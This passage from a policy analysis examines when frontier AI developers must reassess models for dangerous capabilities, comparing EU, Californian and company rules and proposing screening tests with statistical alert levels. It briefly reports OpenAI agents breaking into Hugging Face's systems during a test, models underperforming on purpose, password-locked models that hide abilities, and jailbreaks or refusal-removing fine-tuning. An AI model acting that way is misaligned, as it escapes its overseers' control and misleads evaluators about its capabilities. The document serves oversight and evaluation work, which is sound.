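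OpenAI announced a rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework* on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The same day, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its work on safeguards had become more urgent because of early evidence about its Astra model and the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra on 1 September, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

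### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

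The Code makes screening tests part of the legal regime by having signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life. Signatories choose the trigger points for these tests and must describe and justify them in their frameworks. The trigger points can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much computation the model uses at run time, or what tools it has. The tests can be automated and don't have to meet the detailed quality standards for full evaluations. Depending on the results and on what the company learns from incidents and from monitoring use of the model, it widens the assessment or carries out a full one.

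A company could still write a 4x compute step or a three-month interval into its framework, and it would then be expected under the Code to follow that rule. It could also choose something much looser. On a plain reading, though, it can't treat the light tests as optional, and OpenAI's "may from time to time" is weaker than the text it is supposed to implement.

The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and again whenever the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. OpenAI took its material-change test from this rule, but the Code gives a longer list of examples. The list includes serious incidents and near misses, including those involving a similar model, as well as new tools, more run-time computation, and developments that undermine the validity of earlier tests or materially improve evaluation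 methods.

That last example matters most for this subject because it means that a better scaffold or a faulty test can force a new assessment of a model that hasn't changed. OpenAI's examples don't include this case. They are only examples, so the company may well apply its rule the same way, but a reader of its framework would not learn that an advance in elicitation can be a trigger.

The deadline depends on what prompted the new assessment. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the assessment and update the model's report before the changed version goes on the market. If the reason is external, such as a new jailbreak or a better test, it has a "reasonable amount of time". It then has five business days to give the updated report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

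Signatories also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. The exemptions match those in OpenAI's framework, except that the Code exempts a model that hasn't changed, while OpenAI exempts one that hasn't "materially" changed. Companies adjust their models constantly, so whether a report is due could depend on that word.

Google DeepMind's policy has moved towards similar language. Version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and another when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It also sets no numerical threshold for "meaningful" or "materially".

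### How a model inherits an earlier result

The Code has a formal procedure for letting one model rely on another's assessment. The older model must qualify as a "safe reference model". Normally this means that it has gone through the full process with an acceptable result, that the company knows it well enough to make the comparison, and that nothing has since cast doubt on its safety. The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

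- The company foresees no materially different ways in which the new model could cause that harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The company knows of no other difference, for example in design, tools or safeguards, that would foreseeably increase the risk.

If a model qualifies, the company can skip parts of the process, such as having independent outside evaluators test the model for that risk.

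This is stricter than the *Preparedness Framework*'s rule for distilled and fine-tuned models. OpenAI assumes that such a model is no more dangerous unless it has reason to think otherwise, while the Code requires benchmark scores first, with a margin for uncertainty in the comparison. But companies may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and these add up. If every newly cleared model could serve as the reference for the next, ten steps of 2 points each would take the invented developer from 35 to 55. The Code prevents this by requiring that the reference model has itself gone through the full process, so a regulator should be reluctant to relax that requirement.

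The Code also covers the smaller model that the hypothetical developer cleared by comparing it with a larger one. Once a new scaffold casts doubt on the larger model, that model no longer counts as a safe reference. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

Six months seems too long, because the smaller model stays on the market in the meantime and the new scaffold might work on it just as well. The developer could find out in a few days by running the same 100 tasks with the new scaffold. A better rule would require that test immediately and allow six months for the rest of the assessment.

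### When somebody else modifies the model

A company that modifies another company's model can become responsible for the result as the provider of a new model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give an indicative criterion, which is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company takes on a provider's duties when its modification uses more than 10²⁵. If the company doesn't know the original figure, and the original is a model with systemic risk, it instead uses a third of the legal threshold of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

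The Commission, by contrast, treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. A large round of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't legally create a new model. But if it changes the model's capabilities enough to undermine the old assessment, the Code requires a new assessment.

The one-third rule is one of the few fixed numbers left, but it is close to useless as a measure of danger. Like all compute rules, it misses modifications that take little compute, and those include the ones that matter most for misuse. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, or trains it on hacking, can take far less than 1% of the original compute. The Commission itself expected few modifications to reach the criterion at first. The rule does keep small firms that adapt a model for customer service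 from having to assess it for biological weapons, which was probably the aim.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

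The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires the large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they determine when a modification is large enough to need a new report. They must comply with those frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Companies know their models better than legislators do, and if they define "substantial modification" themselves, the law won't need an amendment whenever training methods change. Publication also lets outsiders compare the definitions and embarrass a company that sets its threshold too high. However, a company takes on less legal risk with a vague definition than with a precise one. If it defines a substantial modification as any update that lets the model solve 5 more of the 100 hacking tasks, a prosecutor can check whether an update qualifies, but there is very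 little to enforce if the company writes that it considers all relevant factors.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its framework under the California law, does not define "substantially modified". The closest passage, on light touch evaluations, names the release of an updated model as a possible trigger point. A reader can't tell from the framework whether an update that raised a hacking score from 35 to 45 would need a new transparency report. Anthropic deals with the California law in separate compliance documents and reserves its own policy for the risks it considers most important.

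California requires large developers to report to its Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they have told the office about. Each report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but here too the law doesn't require a new test. Anthropic dropped the same three-month interval for its own tests in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the California law, requiring large developers to publish frameworks and to report when they deploy a model. A developer that has already worked out when to repeat assessments under California's law should therefore have little more to do for New York.

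### The rules side by side

| Rule | What fires it | Who decides | What must follow | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Report | The calendar | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve | Report on all public models and the riskiest internal ones | Every 3 to 6 months |
| Anthropic, public models | "Significantly more capable" than all models analysed before | Anthropic | Published analysis of the model | When it deploys the model |
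| Anthropic, internal models | Misalignment or automated-research risks that could significantly exceed earlier ones | Anthropic | Published analysis of the model | 30 days after its determination |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Safety Advisory Group in doubtful cases | Automated tests, then a deep dive if the group asks for one | Before deployment |
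| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Basis for accepting the risks "materially undermined" | OpenAI | Risk assessment and, as appropriate, an updated report | No deadline; a check every 6 months |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Google DeepMind | Further risk assessment | No fixed interval |
| EU Code, light tests | Trigger points in the company's own framework | The company | Lighter-touch evaluation, widened if necessary | At each trigger point |
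| EU Code, full assessment | Justification for accepting the risks "materially undermined" | The company, under AI Office supervision | Full assessment and updated report | Before a deliberate change goes on sale; otherwise a "reasonable" time |
| EU guidelines, modified models | More than a third of the original training compute | Modifier, under the Commission's criterion | Modifier takes on a provider's duties | Before the modified model goes on sale |
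| California | New or "substantially modified" model | The developer, by its own published criteria | Transparency report | Before or at deployment |

The differences are clearest when the model stays the same, as when the outside researcher's scaffold raises the invented model from 35 solved tasks to 55. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to reassess because the improved test method has undermined the developer's verdict. OpenAI's material-change test should lead to the same result.

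Anthropic's two extra rules would not apply to an outsider's scaffold, because they compare one model with another, so the finding could wait for the next Risk Report. California's reporting duty would not apply either, because nobody has modified or deployed a model. The *Preparedness Framework* applies to new and updated deployments, which do not include the scaffold. OpenAI does promise to watch for better elicitation techniques and "reassess our evaluations as needed", but reviewing the tests might not lead it to rerun them on old models.

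If the developer itself trains the model further and the score rises from 35 to 41, it is much harder to predict which of these rules apply, because each depends on what the company considers significant, material or substantial.

### Discretion or fixed numbers

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

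Two of the criteria concern repeated testing. The first is how often a company commits to run its evaluations, with a preference for intervals set in both effective compute and time. The second is whether the company explains how it allows for improvements made after training. The scores measure only written commitments, so a company with excellent promises and poor tests would score well. Giving credit for a compute interval is also debatable, because compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. But the time interval and the allowance for later gains are reasonable to ask for, and Anthropic has since dropped its rule of testing after a 4x increase in effective compute or six months.

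The case for letting companies decide when to reassess is fairly strong, though limited. Fixed numbers go out of date, as the compute multiples did, and companies can see a new kind of capability long before a legislator or standards body has defined it. A fixed rule can also require unnecessary full assessments of models still far below the threshold.

This discretion is a problem because the company that exercises it also pays for the test and loses sales if it delays a release. The company may also fail to notice faster progress. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing to investors that it had not always immediately recognised a significant acceleration in the development of its models and might miss one again, UA.News reported. That undermines a rule whose 30 days begin only when Anthropic determines that an internal model is riskier. Such determinations are also open to reasonable disagreement.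 METR and Anthropic had access to much of the same evidence but could not agree on whether the models of 15 July had crossed a line. They did agree that the risk was low, so the disagreement did no obvious harm this time.

OpenAI has recently proposed a return to numerical limits. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want shared standards requiring companies to show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits on perplexity and other evaluations.

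Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *L* is the average cross-entropy loss for each unit of text, using natural logarithms, then

perplexity = e^*L*.

A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity. The formula uses the same loss that Anthropic suggested in 2023 for calculating effective compute, so the proposal has much the same problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that values are hard to compare between companies. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check.

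The "other evaluations" would have to detect the gains that perplexity misses, so the proposal would depend on how well those evaluations were chosen.

A better number would come from the dangerous-capability tests themselves. A developer could commit to running a quick automated test on every update and every few months, and a full assessment whenever the score rises by a stated number of points or comes within a stated distance of the threshold. It could still order a full assessment earlier for any reason. Experts would still decide what a result means, but they couldn't choose to skip the assessment. The tests would miss dangers they don't cover, so the developer would also need something like OpenAI's written list of conditions. The European and Californian rules already allow a company to adopt this approach, and both would give the commitment some legal weight.

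Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a law that would make companies assess the risks of new frontier models before they begin training them or deploying them internally, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test the models, and regulators could block a release, internal use or further training if they found the risks unacceptable. A company could then no longer skip a test by judging its own update insignificant, but the regulator would still need to define which models count as new.

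## How to tell whether an update is significant

An update is significant if it could change the conclusion of a dangerous capability assessment. That depends on how much the update adds to the dangerous capability and how close the model already was to the threshold. Extensive retraining might leave one model harmless, while a single new tool might take another past a threshold. Company policies and laws use vague phrases such as "substantially modified", but a developer can measure the change with cheap tests, an alert level chosen in advance and fairly simple statistics.

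### How each kind of update can matter

A new pretraining run can improve every capability at once, including some the developer has no test for. The earliest sign is a drop in perplexity. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can measure perplexity on scientific or technical text during training, before ordinary benchmarks are very useful. Since any dangerous capability may have improved, the developer should screen for all of them.

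Further reinforcement learning improves a model less evenly, because it works best where a computer can check the answer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives this as one reason AI has advanced faster in hacking than in other dangerous fields. A model with more of this training may know no new facts but get stuck less often in long tasks. Tasks with many steps are therefore the best place to look for a change, and testers should count steps completed as well as tasks finished.

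Fine-tuning a model on one subject can greatly increase one danger. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find and test exploitable software flaws. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it scored 40.3% on a web hacking benchmark, against 32% for Astra. In another test it completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra refused them all. The second comparison mostly measures willingness, since we can't judge Astra's skill from tasks it refused. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber also did better on most of the tasks Astra attempted. The extra training therefore probably added skill too. All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests.

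OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, so no further gain in hacking ability would cross a new threshold. A developer in that position has to track the evaluation scores directly and check whether its safeguards still work against a stronger model.

A new tool can give a model an ability it lacks. A model that could only give advice may be able to do some of the laboratory work itself once the developer connects it to the equipment. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes a model that could be connected to such equipment and make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. To see what a tool adds, testers can run the same tasks with and without it, then check the logs at the steps where the model used to fail.

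The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a longer context window, which lets a model take in more text at once, might not need extra testing if it doesn't let an attacker do anything new. That is reasonable for a chat service but less so for hacking, where a model might find more flaws if it can read a whole program at once or keep every step of a long attack in context. If the longer window did make a model better at hacking, its scores would rise on tasks with a lot of material but not on short ones.

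Letting a model use more tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) at run time can have a similar effect. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The model solved five of the six longest hacking tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time. Testers can plot the score against the number of tokens. If the score is still rising at the highest limit they tried, a developer that raises its product's limit should expect the product to become more capable.

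Compression usually makes a model slightly less likely to succeed at each attempt, but it makes attempts cheaper. Suppose a model breaks into a system in 10% of attempts, and an attacker can afford ten. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success. If the compressed version succeeds in only 8% of attempts but costs half as much, the attacker can afford twenty, and the chance rises to 81%. The developer should compare the chance of success for a given budget as well as per attempt.

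### Why one general score is not enough

Updates affect abilities unevenly, so a general score can hide a large change in one ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. Its method is more complex than averaging, but a simple average is enough to show the problem.

A developer that tracks only an average of many test scores can miss a large gain in one dangerous capability. For example, an index that averages 20 tests might usually rise by 2 points with each new version. If the score on a hacking test rises by 21 points in the next version and the other nineteen scores rise by 1 point each, the total gain is 40 points and the index still rises by 2.

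Models' hacking ability has risen well above its earlier trend. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by the time a human expert would need, and tracks the length that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

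General scores are still useful as a first filter for weak models. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are less capable than the best, starts with low-cost tests and sets both a general capability threshold and thresholds for particular hazards. General tests can also detect a jump in capability that specialised tests miss. But a developer whose models are near a dangerous level in any field needs a separate screening test for that field.

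### A screening procedure

1. Choose screening tests for each danger. A good test leaves room for improvement. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's suite every time, so a stronger successor could not have scored higher on them. Bova and colleagues found from their model of testing that evaluators should divide their effort between tests close to the model's estimated level and tests of more severe dangers. The first kind tracks steady progress, and the second limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed. Partial credit for unfinished tasks can give earlier warning.

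2. Set the alert level before running the tests. It should have two parts, a score that is too close to the threshold and a rise that is too large wherever the model stands. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers may set the second kind of limit, which guards against sudden jumps that benchmarks don't capture well. It also warns that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it, so a plan fixed in advance can be a nuisance. A developer could allow evaluators to repair the test but require a written reason for any change to the alert level.

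3. Test the new version next to the last one that had a full assessment. Both should get the same prompts, tools and budget, at the highest settings customers can use, and testers should use variants that rarely refuse. In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) made this kind of comparison. AISI tested an updated model, the earlier Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same simulated network, with their cyber safeguards off.

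4. Order a full assessment if the score reaches the alert level or the developer can't rule out that the true level does. OpenAI did much the same with Astra. In its governance framework, OpenAI says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. An unexpectedly low score also needs investigation, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

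5. Keep comparing later updates with the same old version until another full assessment replaces it.

Developers are most likely to go wrong at the fourth step, because they can mistake "we found no significant difference" for proof that there is no difference.

### The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an early checkpoint of Anthropic's model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 runs. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

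The success rate doubled, but ten runs are few, and luck could explain the difference. Fisher's exact test measures how easily. There were 9 successes in 20 runs. If the two checkpoints were equally good, those successes would be spread between the two groups of ten at random, and the chance that exactly *k* of them fall in the first group is

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*) / C(20, 9),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding up the chances of every split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 gives 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37. By the usual standard, which requires a value below 0.05, the difference is not statistically significant.

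Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to reliably detect even a large difference, so this result does not show that the update was insignificant for safety. After 3 successes for the early checkpoint, the newer one would have needed at least 9 out of 10 to meet the 0.05 standard. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. This percentage is the test's power, and statisticians usually aim for at least 80%.

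The number of runs needed for each checkpoint is roughly

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates and *p̄* is their average. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 30% and 60%, the answer is 42 runs each, or a few more with Fisher's test. Smaller changes need far more. To tell 30% from 40%, AISI would need about 356 runs of each checkpoint, and it allows up to 100 million tokens for a single run.

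A newer checkpoint can be probably better than an older one even when the difference in their results is not statistically significant. Suppose the older checkpoint succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, which gives a *p* of 0.37. An evaluator who initially treated every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each checkpoint should now think it about 90% likely that the newer one is better. A developer that skipped a full assessment because of the *p*-value would be ignoring that probability.

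### What an equivalence test asks

An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing has changed and looks for evidence against that, while an equivalence test assumes that the update caused a rise large enough to matter. The developer chooses the smallest such rise, say 10 percentage points, and may treat the two versions as equivalent only if the results make a rise of that size or more implausible. A full equivalence test would also rule out a fall of the same size, but for safety the rise matters most.

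The developer calculates the largest rise compatible with the results, using a one-sided 95% limit, and checks whether it is below 10 points. For the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, the limit is about 57 points, so the newer version fails. It would have failed even if it had scored 3 out of 10, the same as the older version, because identical scores from so few runs are compatible with a rise of about 31 points. If both true rates were 30%, the developer would need around 260 runs of each version for an 80% chance of passing.

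An equivalence test requires many runs, but it gives developers a better incentive than an ordinary significance test. Under a significance test, a developer that does fewer runs is more likely to find "no significant difference" and avoid a full assessment. An equivalence test makes it harder to clear an update with poor evidence, so the developer has a reason to collect more.

The same caution applies to human studies. CSIS mentions a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. Anyone using that result to clear a model needs to know how large an effect the trial could have missed.

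Developers can often learn more without hundreds of extra runs. They can compare how many steps each version completes, since a count of finished attacks leaves out partial progress. The early Mythos Preview checkpoint, for example, completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. They can also give both versions the same tasks and compare the results task by task. In the invented example, the old version solves 35 of 100 hacking tasks. Suppose an update solves 8 tasks that the old version failed but fails 2 that the old version solved, for a total of 41. The standard error of the 6-point difference is about 6.8 points if evaluators treat the totals as coming from separate sets of tasks, but about 3.1 if they compare task by task, because most tasks had the same result both times.

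Some results don't need this kind of statistics. No model, including the early checkpoint, had completed AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower". The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 runs. This shows that the newer version can do it, though three successes are too few to prove that the early version couldn't have done it with more attempts. A sensible alert level would therefore include the first completion of any important task.

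AISI concluded from these results that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best models can do. This is a problem for developers that want to assess a nearly finished model while they complete its training, because the results may not hold for the final version. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers are exploring this approach and using automated measurements to check that later changes stay within acceptable limits, but that these techniques aren't yet reliable. Until they are, the last checkpoint before release needs its own screening test.

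### Small updates that add up

Suppose a developer orders a full assessment only when an update scores at least 5 points more than the version before it. It then releases five updates that each add 3 points. None of them triggers a full assessment, but together they raise the model's score from 35 to its threshold of 50.

Significance tests don't help if the developer applies them one update at a time. On 100 tasks, a simple comparison of totals gives a *p* of about 0.66 for scores of 35 and 38, and the later updates give similar values. For scores of 35 and 50, the same comparison gives about 0.03.

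If the developer compares every update with the last fully assessed version, the second update triggers the rule, because 41 is 6 points above 35. The developer has to keep the old version and rerun it whenever the test changes, but this is a small burden compared with failing to notice that a model has crossed the threshold. The developer should also compare the whole product, since small changes in training, tools and run-time budget can add up, even if different teams make them and each considers its own change minor.

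### Weighing the cost of a full assessment

The alert level should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let *C* be the cost of a full assessment, including any delay to the release, and *L* the expected harm if the model has crossed the threshold and nobody notices. Let *p* be the chance that it has crossed, and *s* the chance that a full assessment would discover this in time to prevent the harm. A full assessment is worth its cost if

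*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*s* × *L*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full assessment costs $2 million and would catch 80% of capability threshold crossings, and that an unnoticed crossing would cause $500 million of expected harm. The developer should then order an assessment whenever the chance of a crossing is above 2 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.5%.

To set an alert level, the developer needs to know how accurate its screening test is. With 100 tasks, a model whose true level is 50% will score within about 5 points of 50% in two-thirds of tests. If the developer knows nothing else about the update, a score of 37% leaves roughly a 0.5% chance that the true level is 50% or more, so the alert level should be about 37%.

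| Invented situation | Cost of a missed crossing | Assess if the chance is above | Alert level on 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer counts all the harm | $500 million | 0.5% | 37 |
| Safeguards already prevent 90% of the harm | $50 million | 5% | 42 |
| Developer counts only its own losses | $20 million | 12.5% | 44 |

A developer can justify a higher alert level if it already has safeguards that work and has tested them against the stronger model. The alert level in the last row is harder to justify. The developer has the same model and evidence as in the first row, but it ignores most of the harm because other people would suffer it. This is a good reason for regulators, or at least outside reviewers, to examine alert levels before a developer uses them.

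The harm from a missed crossing is extremely hard to estimate, and anyone could choose a figure that gives the answer they want. The rule is still useful because it makes the developer write down its assumptions. If the developer thinks a 5% chance of a crossing doesn't justify a $2 million assessment that it expects would catch 80% of crossings, it is assuming that a missed crossing would cost less than $50 million. That assumption would be difficult to defend for an ability that might help someone kill thousands of people.

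### Would low alert levels bury the evaluators?

One objection to an alert level of 37 is that it would cause too many false alarms. It is only 2 points above the old score, so an update that changed nothing would reach it by chance about a third of the time. A developer with 50 such updates a year would order around 17 unnecessary full assessments, at a cost of $34 million. Its evaluators would also have less time for each assessment and might start to treat alerts as a formality. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024 for testing less often.

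Raising the alert level would save money but miss more crossings, so adding a second, larger screening test is better. Suppose every update that reaches 37 takes a second test with 400 new tasks. This test is twice as precise as the first, so the same 0.5% standard gives an alert level of about 43.5. Of the 50 unchanged updates, around 17 would take the second test, and almost none would go on to a full assessment. A model exactly at the threshold would still reach a full assessment about 99% of the time.

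These figures allow only for chance variation in the scores. If the developer also allows 5 points for better elicitation after release, both alert levels fall by 5 points. Most updates that leave capability unchanged would then need the second test, and two or three a year would go on to an unnecessary full assessment. This extra testing seems acceptable.

Developers can reduce the work further by assessing the most capable version they plan to offer, with every tool and the largest budget. They can then release weaker configurations without a new full assessment, as long as nothing else about them raises the risk. They can also combine several small updates into one release and screen them together.

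The objection is stronger for dangers that have no cheap and accurate screening test. A developer can run 400 automated hacking tasks in a few days, but it can't run a laboratory study of 400 novices after every update to see whether the model helps them. For biological weapons, it may have to rely on written tests that measure practical help rather poorly, and a low alert level would lead to many expensive studies. It may then do better to assume the model has crossed the threshold and add the safeguards straight away. The Frontier Model Forum describes a version of this approach, in which developers add safeguards strong enough for any plausible result and continue the detailed assessment during a limited release.

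## How better elicitation overturns earlier results

Scores can also rise without any update to the model, when somebody finds a better way to use it. A model's measured capability is the best score that any method tried so far has produced. If *M* is the set of methods tried and *S*(*m*) is the model's score with method *m*, the measured capability is

*C*(*M*) = max *S*(*m*), over all *m* in *M*.

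A new elicitation method can raise a model's best recorded result but can't lower it, because testers keep the old result if the new method does worse. New methods do worse more often than one might expect. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, cite earlier experiments in which models performed worse when they worked for longer.

The elicitation gap is the best score that available methods could produce, minus *C*(*M*). For the invented model, the gap was at least 20 points by the time the outsider's scaffold raised the score from 35 to 55.

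Better elicitation can overturn a finding that a model is below a capability threshold, because that finding holds only for the methods tried so far. A sound finding that the model is above the threshold still stands, because at least one method has already elicited the capability. If a model is rated "High but not Critical", better elicitation could show that it is Critical, but not that it falls below High.

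Testers can wrongly conclude that a model has a dangerous capability if they try many elicitation methods and report only the best score. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good, each with a true success rate of 45%. On 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will average about 53%. The developer would then report that its model had passed a 50% threshold when it hadn't. Testers can avoid this error by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring it on another, but this takes time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that giving outside evaluators more time and access would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, partly because the evaluators could repeat their tests.

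An elicitation method can also supply the ability it is meant to test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses translation as an example. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair test of its French, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt gives it part of the answer. For dangerous capabilities, how much help to allow depends on the attacker. If attackers can get similar material or train the model themselves, the assessment should include that help.

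### How each method raises a score

Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a hacking test aren't the same amount of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted gains into training compute. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is

gain = *C*′ / *C*,

where *C* is the compute used to train the model and *C*′ is the compute that would have produced the same improvement without the method. They ran no experiments of their own. Mostly they looked in other people's papers for a small model that used the method and beat a larger model that didn't.

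"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed methods for improving models after training and found that most raised performance by more than a 5x increase in training compute would, and some by more than a 20x increase would. Anthropic's early policies called for new tests at a 4x increase, although a 5x gain from one of these methods usually applies to one kind of task, while more training helps with nearly everything. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The paper estimates that the compute behind GPT-4 cost about $50 million, and 1% of that is $500,000, so far more people could afford to improve a leading model than to train one.

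The individual estimates are rough. In one case, using 200 times as much training compute raised a maths score by 20 points, and a better way of checking answers raised it by 8. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the better checking was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8. Similar reasoning gave a factor of 1.2 million for another method, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of their figures look implausibly high.

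Prompting is the cheapest method. A few solved examples in the prompt show the model what kind of answer to give, and on one language benchmark they gave a gain of more than 26x. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9x on many benchmarks, because the model can build on intermediate results it has written down. Current models mostly do this without being asked, so asking probably no longer helps.

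Repeated attempts help when there is a way to pick out the good one. In one experiment from the survey, a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model, trained to judge them, submitted the most promising. With this help, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion. Voting is a simpler way to choose, and it works if the model's mistakes vary between attempts, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, the wrong answer will win the vote.

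Tools do the things a model is bad at. A 6.7-billion-parameter model with a calculator, a search engine and a few other aids outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. A scaffold can add memory, planning and a chance to recover from mistakes. With a scaffold that let it explore several approaches to a programming problem, test its code and go back when an approach failed, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with basic prompts, but used about 80 times the usual computation at run time.

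Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, either to bring out an ability the model already has or to teach it a new one. This distinction matters little in practice for a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can do both.

Refusals can make a capable model look harmless, so testers need a version that answers every request. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely reported results both with and without safety measures. Google's published tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safety measures, even though customers could remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on data of their choice. A low score on such a test measures how well the safeguards worked at the time, so a new jailbreak can raise the score a great deal without any change in the model's underlying capabilities.

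### Recovering an ability that testers know is there

Testers usually can't measure how much an elicitation method has missed, because they don't know what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the results with the models' scores with the password. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code.

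Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. For tasks with long answers, a single worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn very little from a one-letter answer. Training on one kind of problem also recovered hidden abilities on other kinds, including abilities hidden behind a different password.

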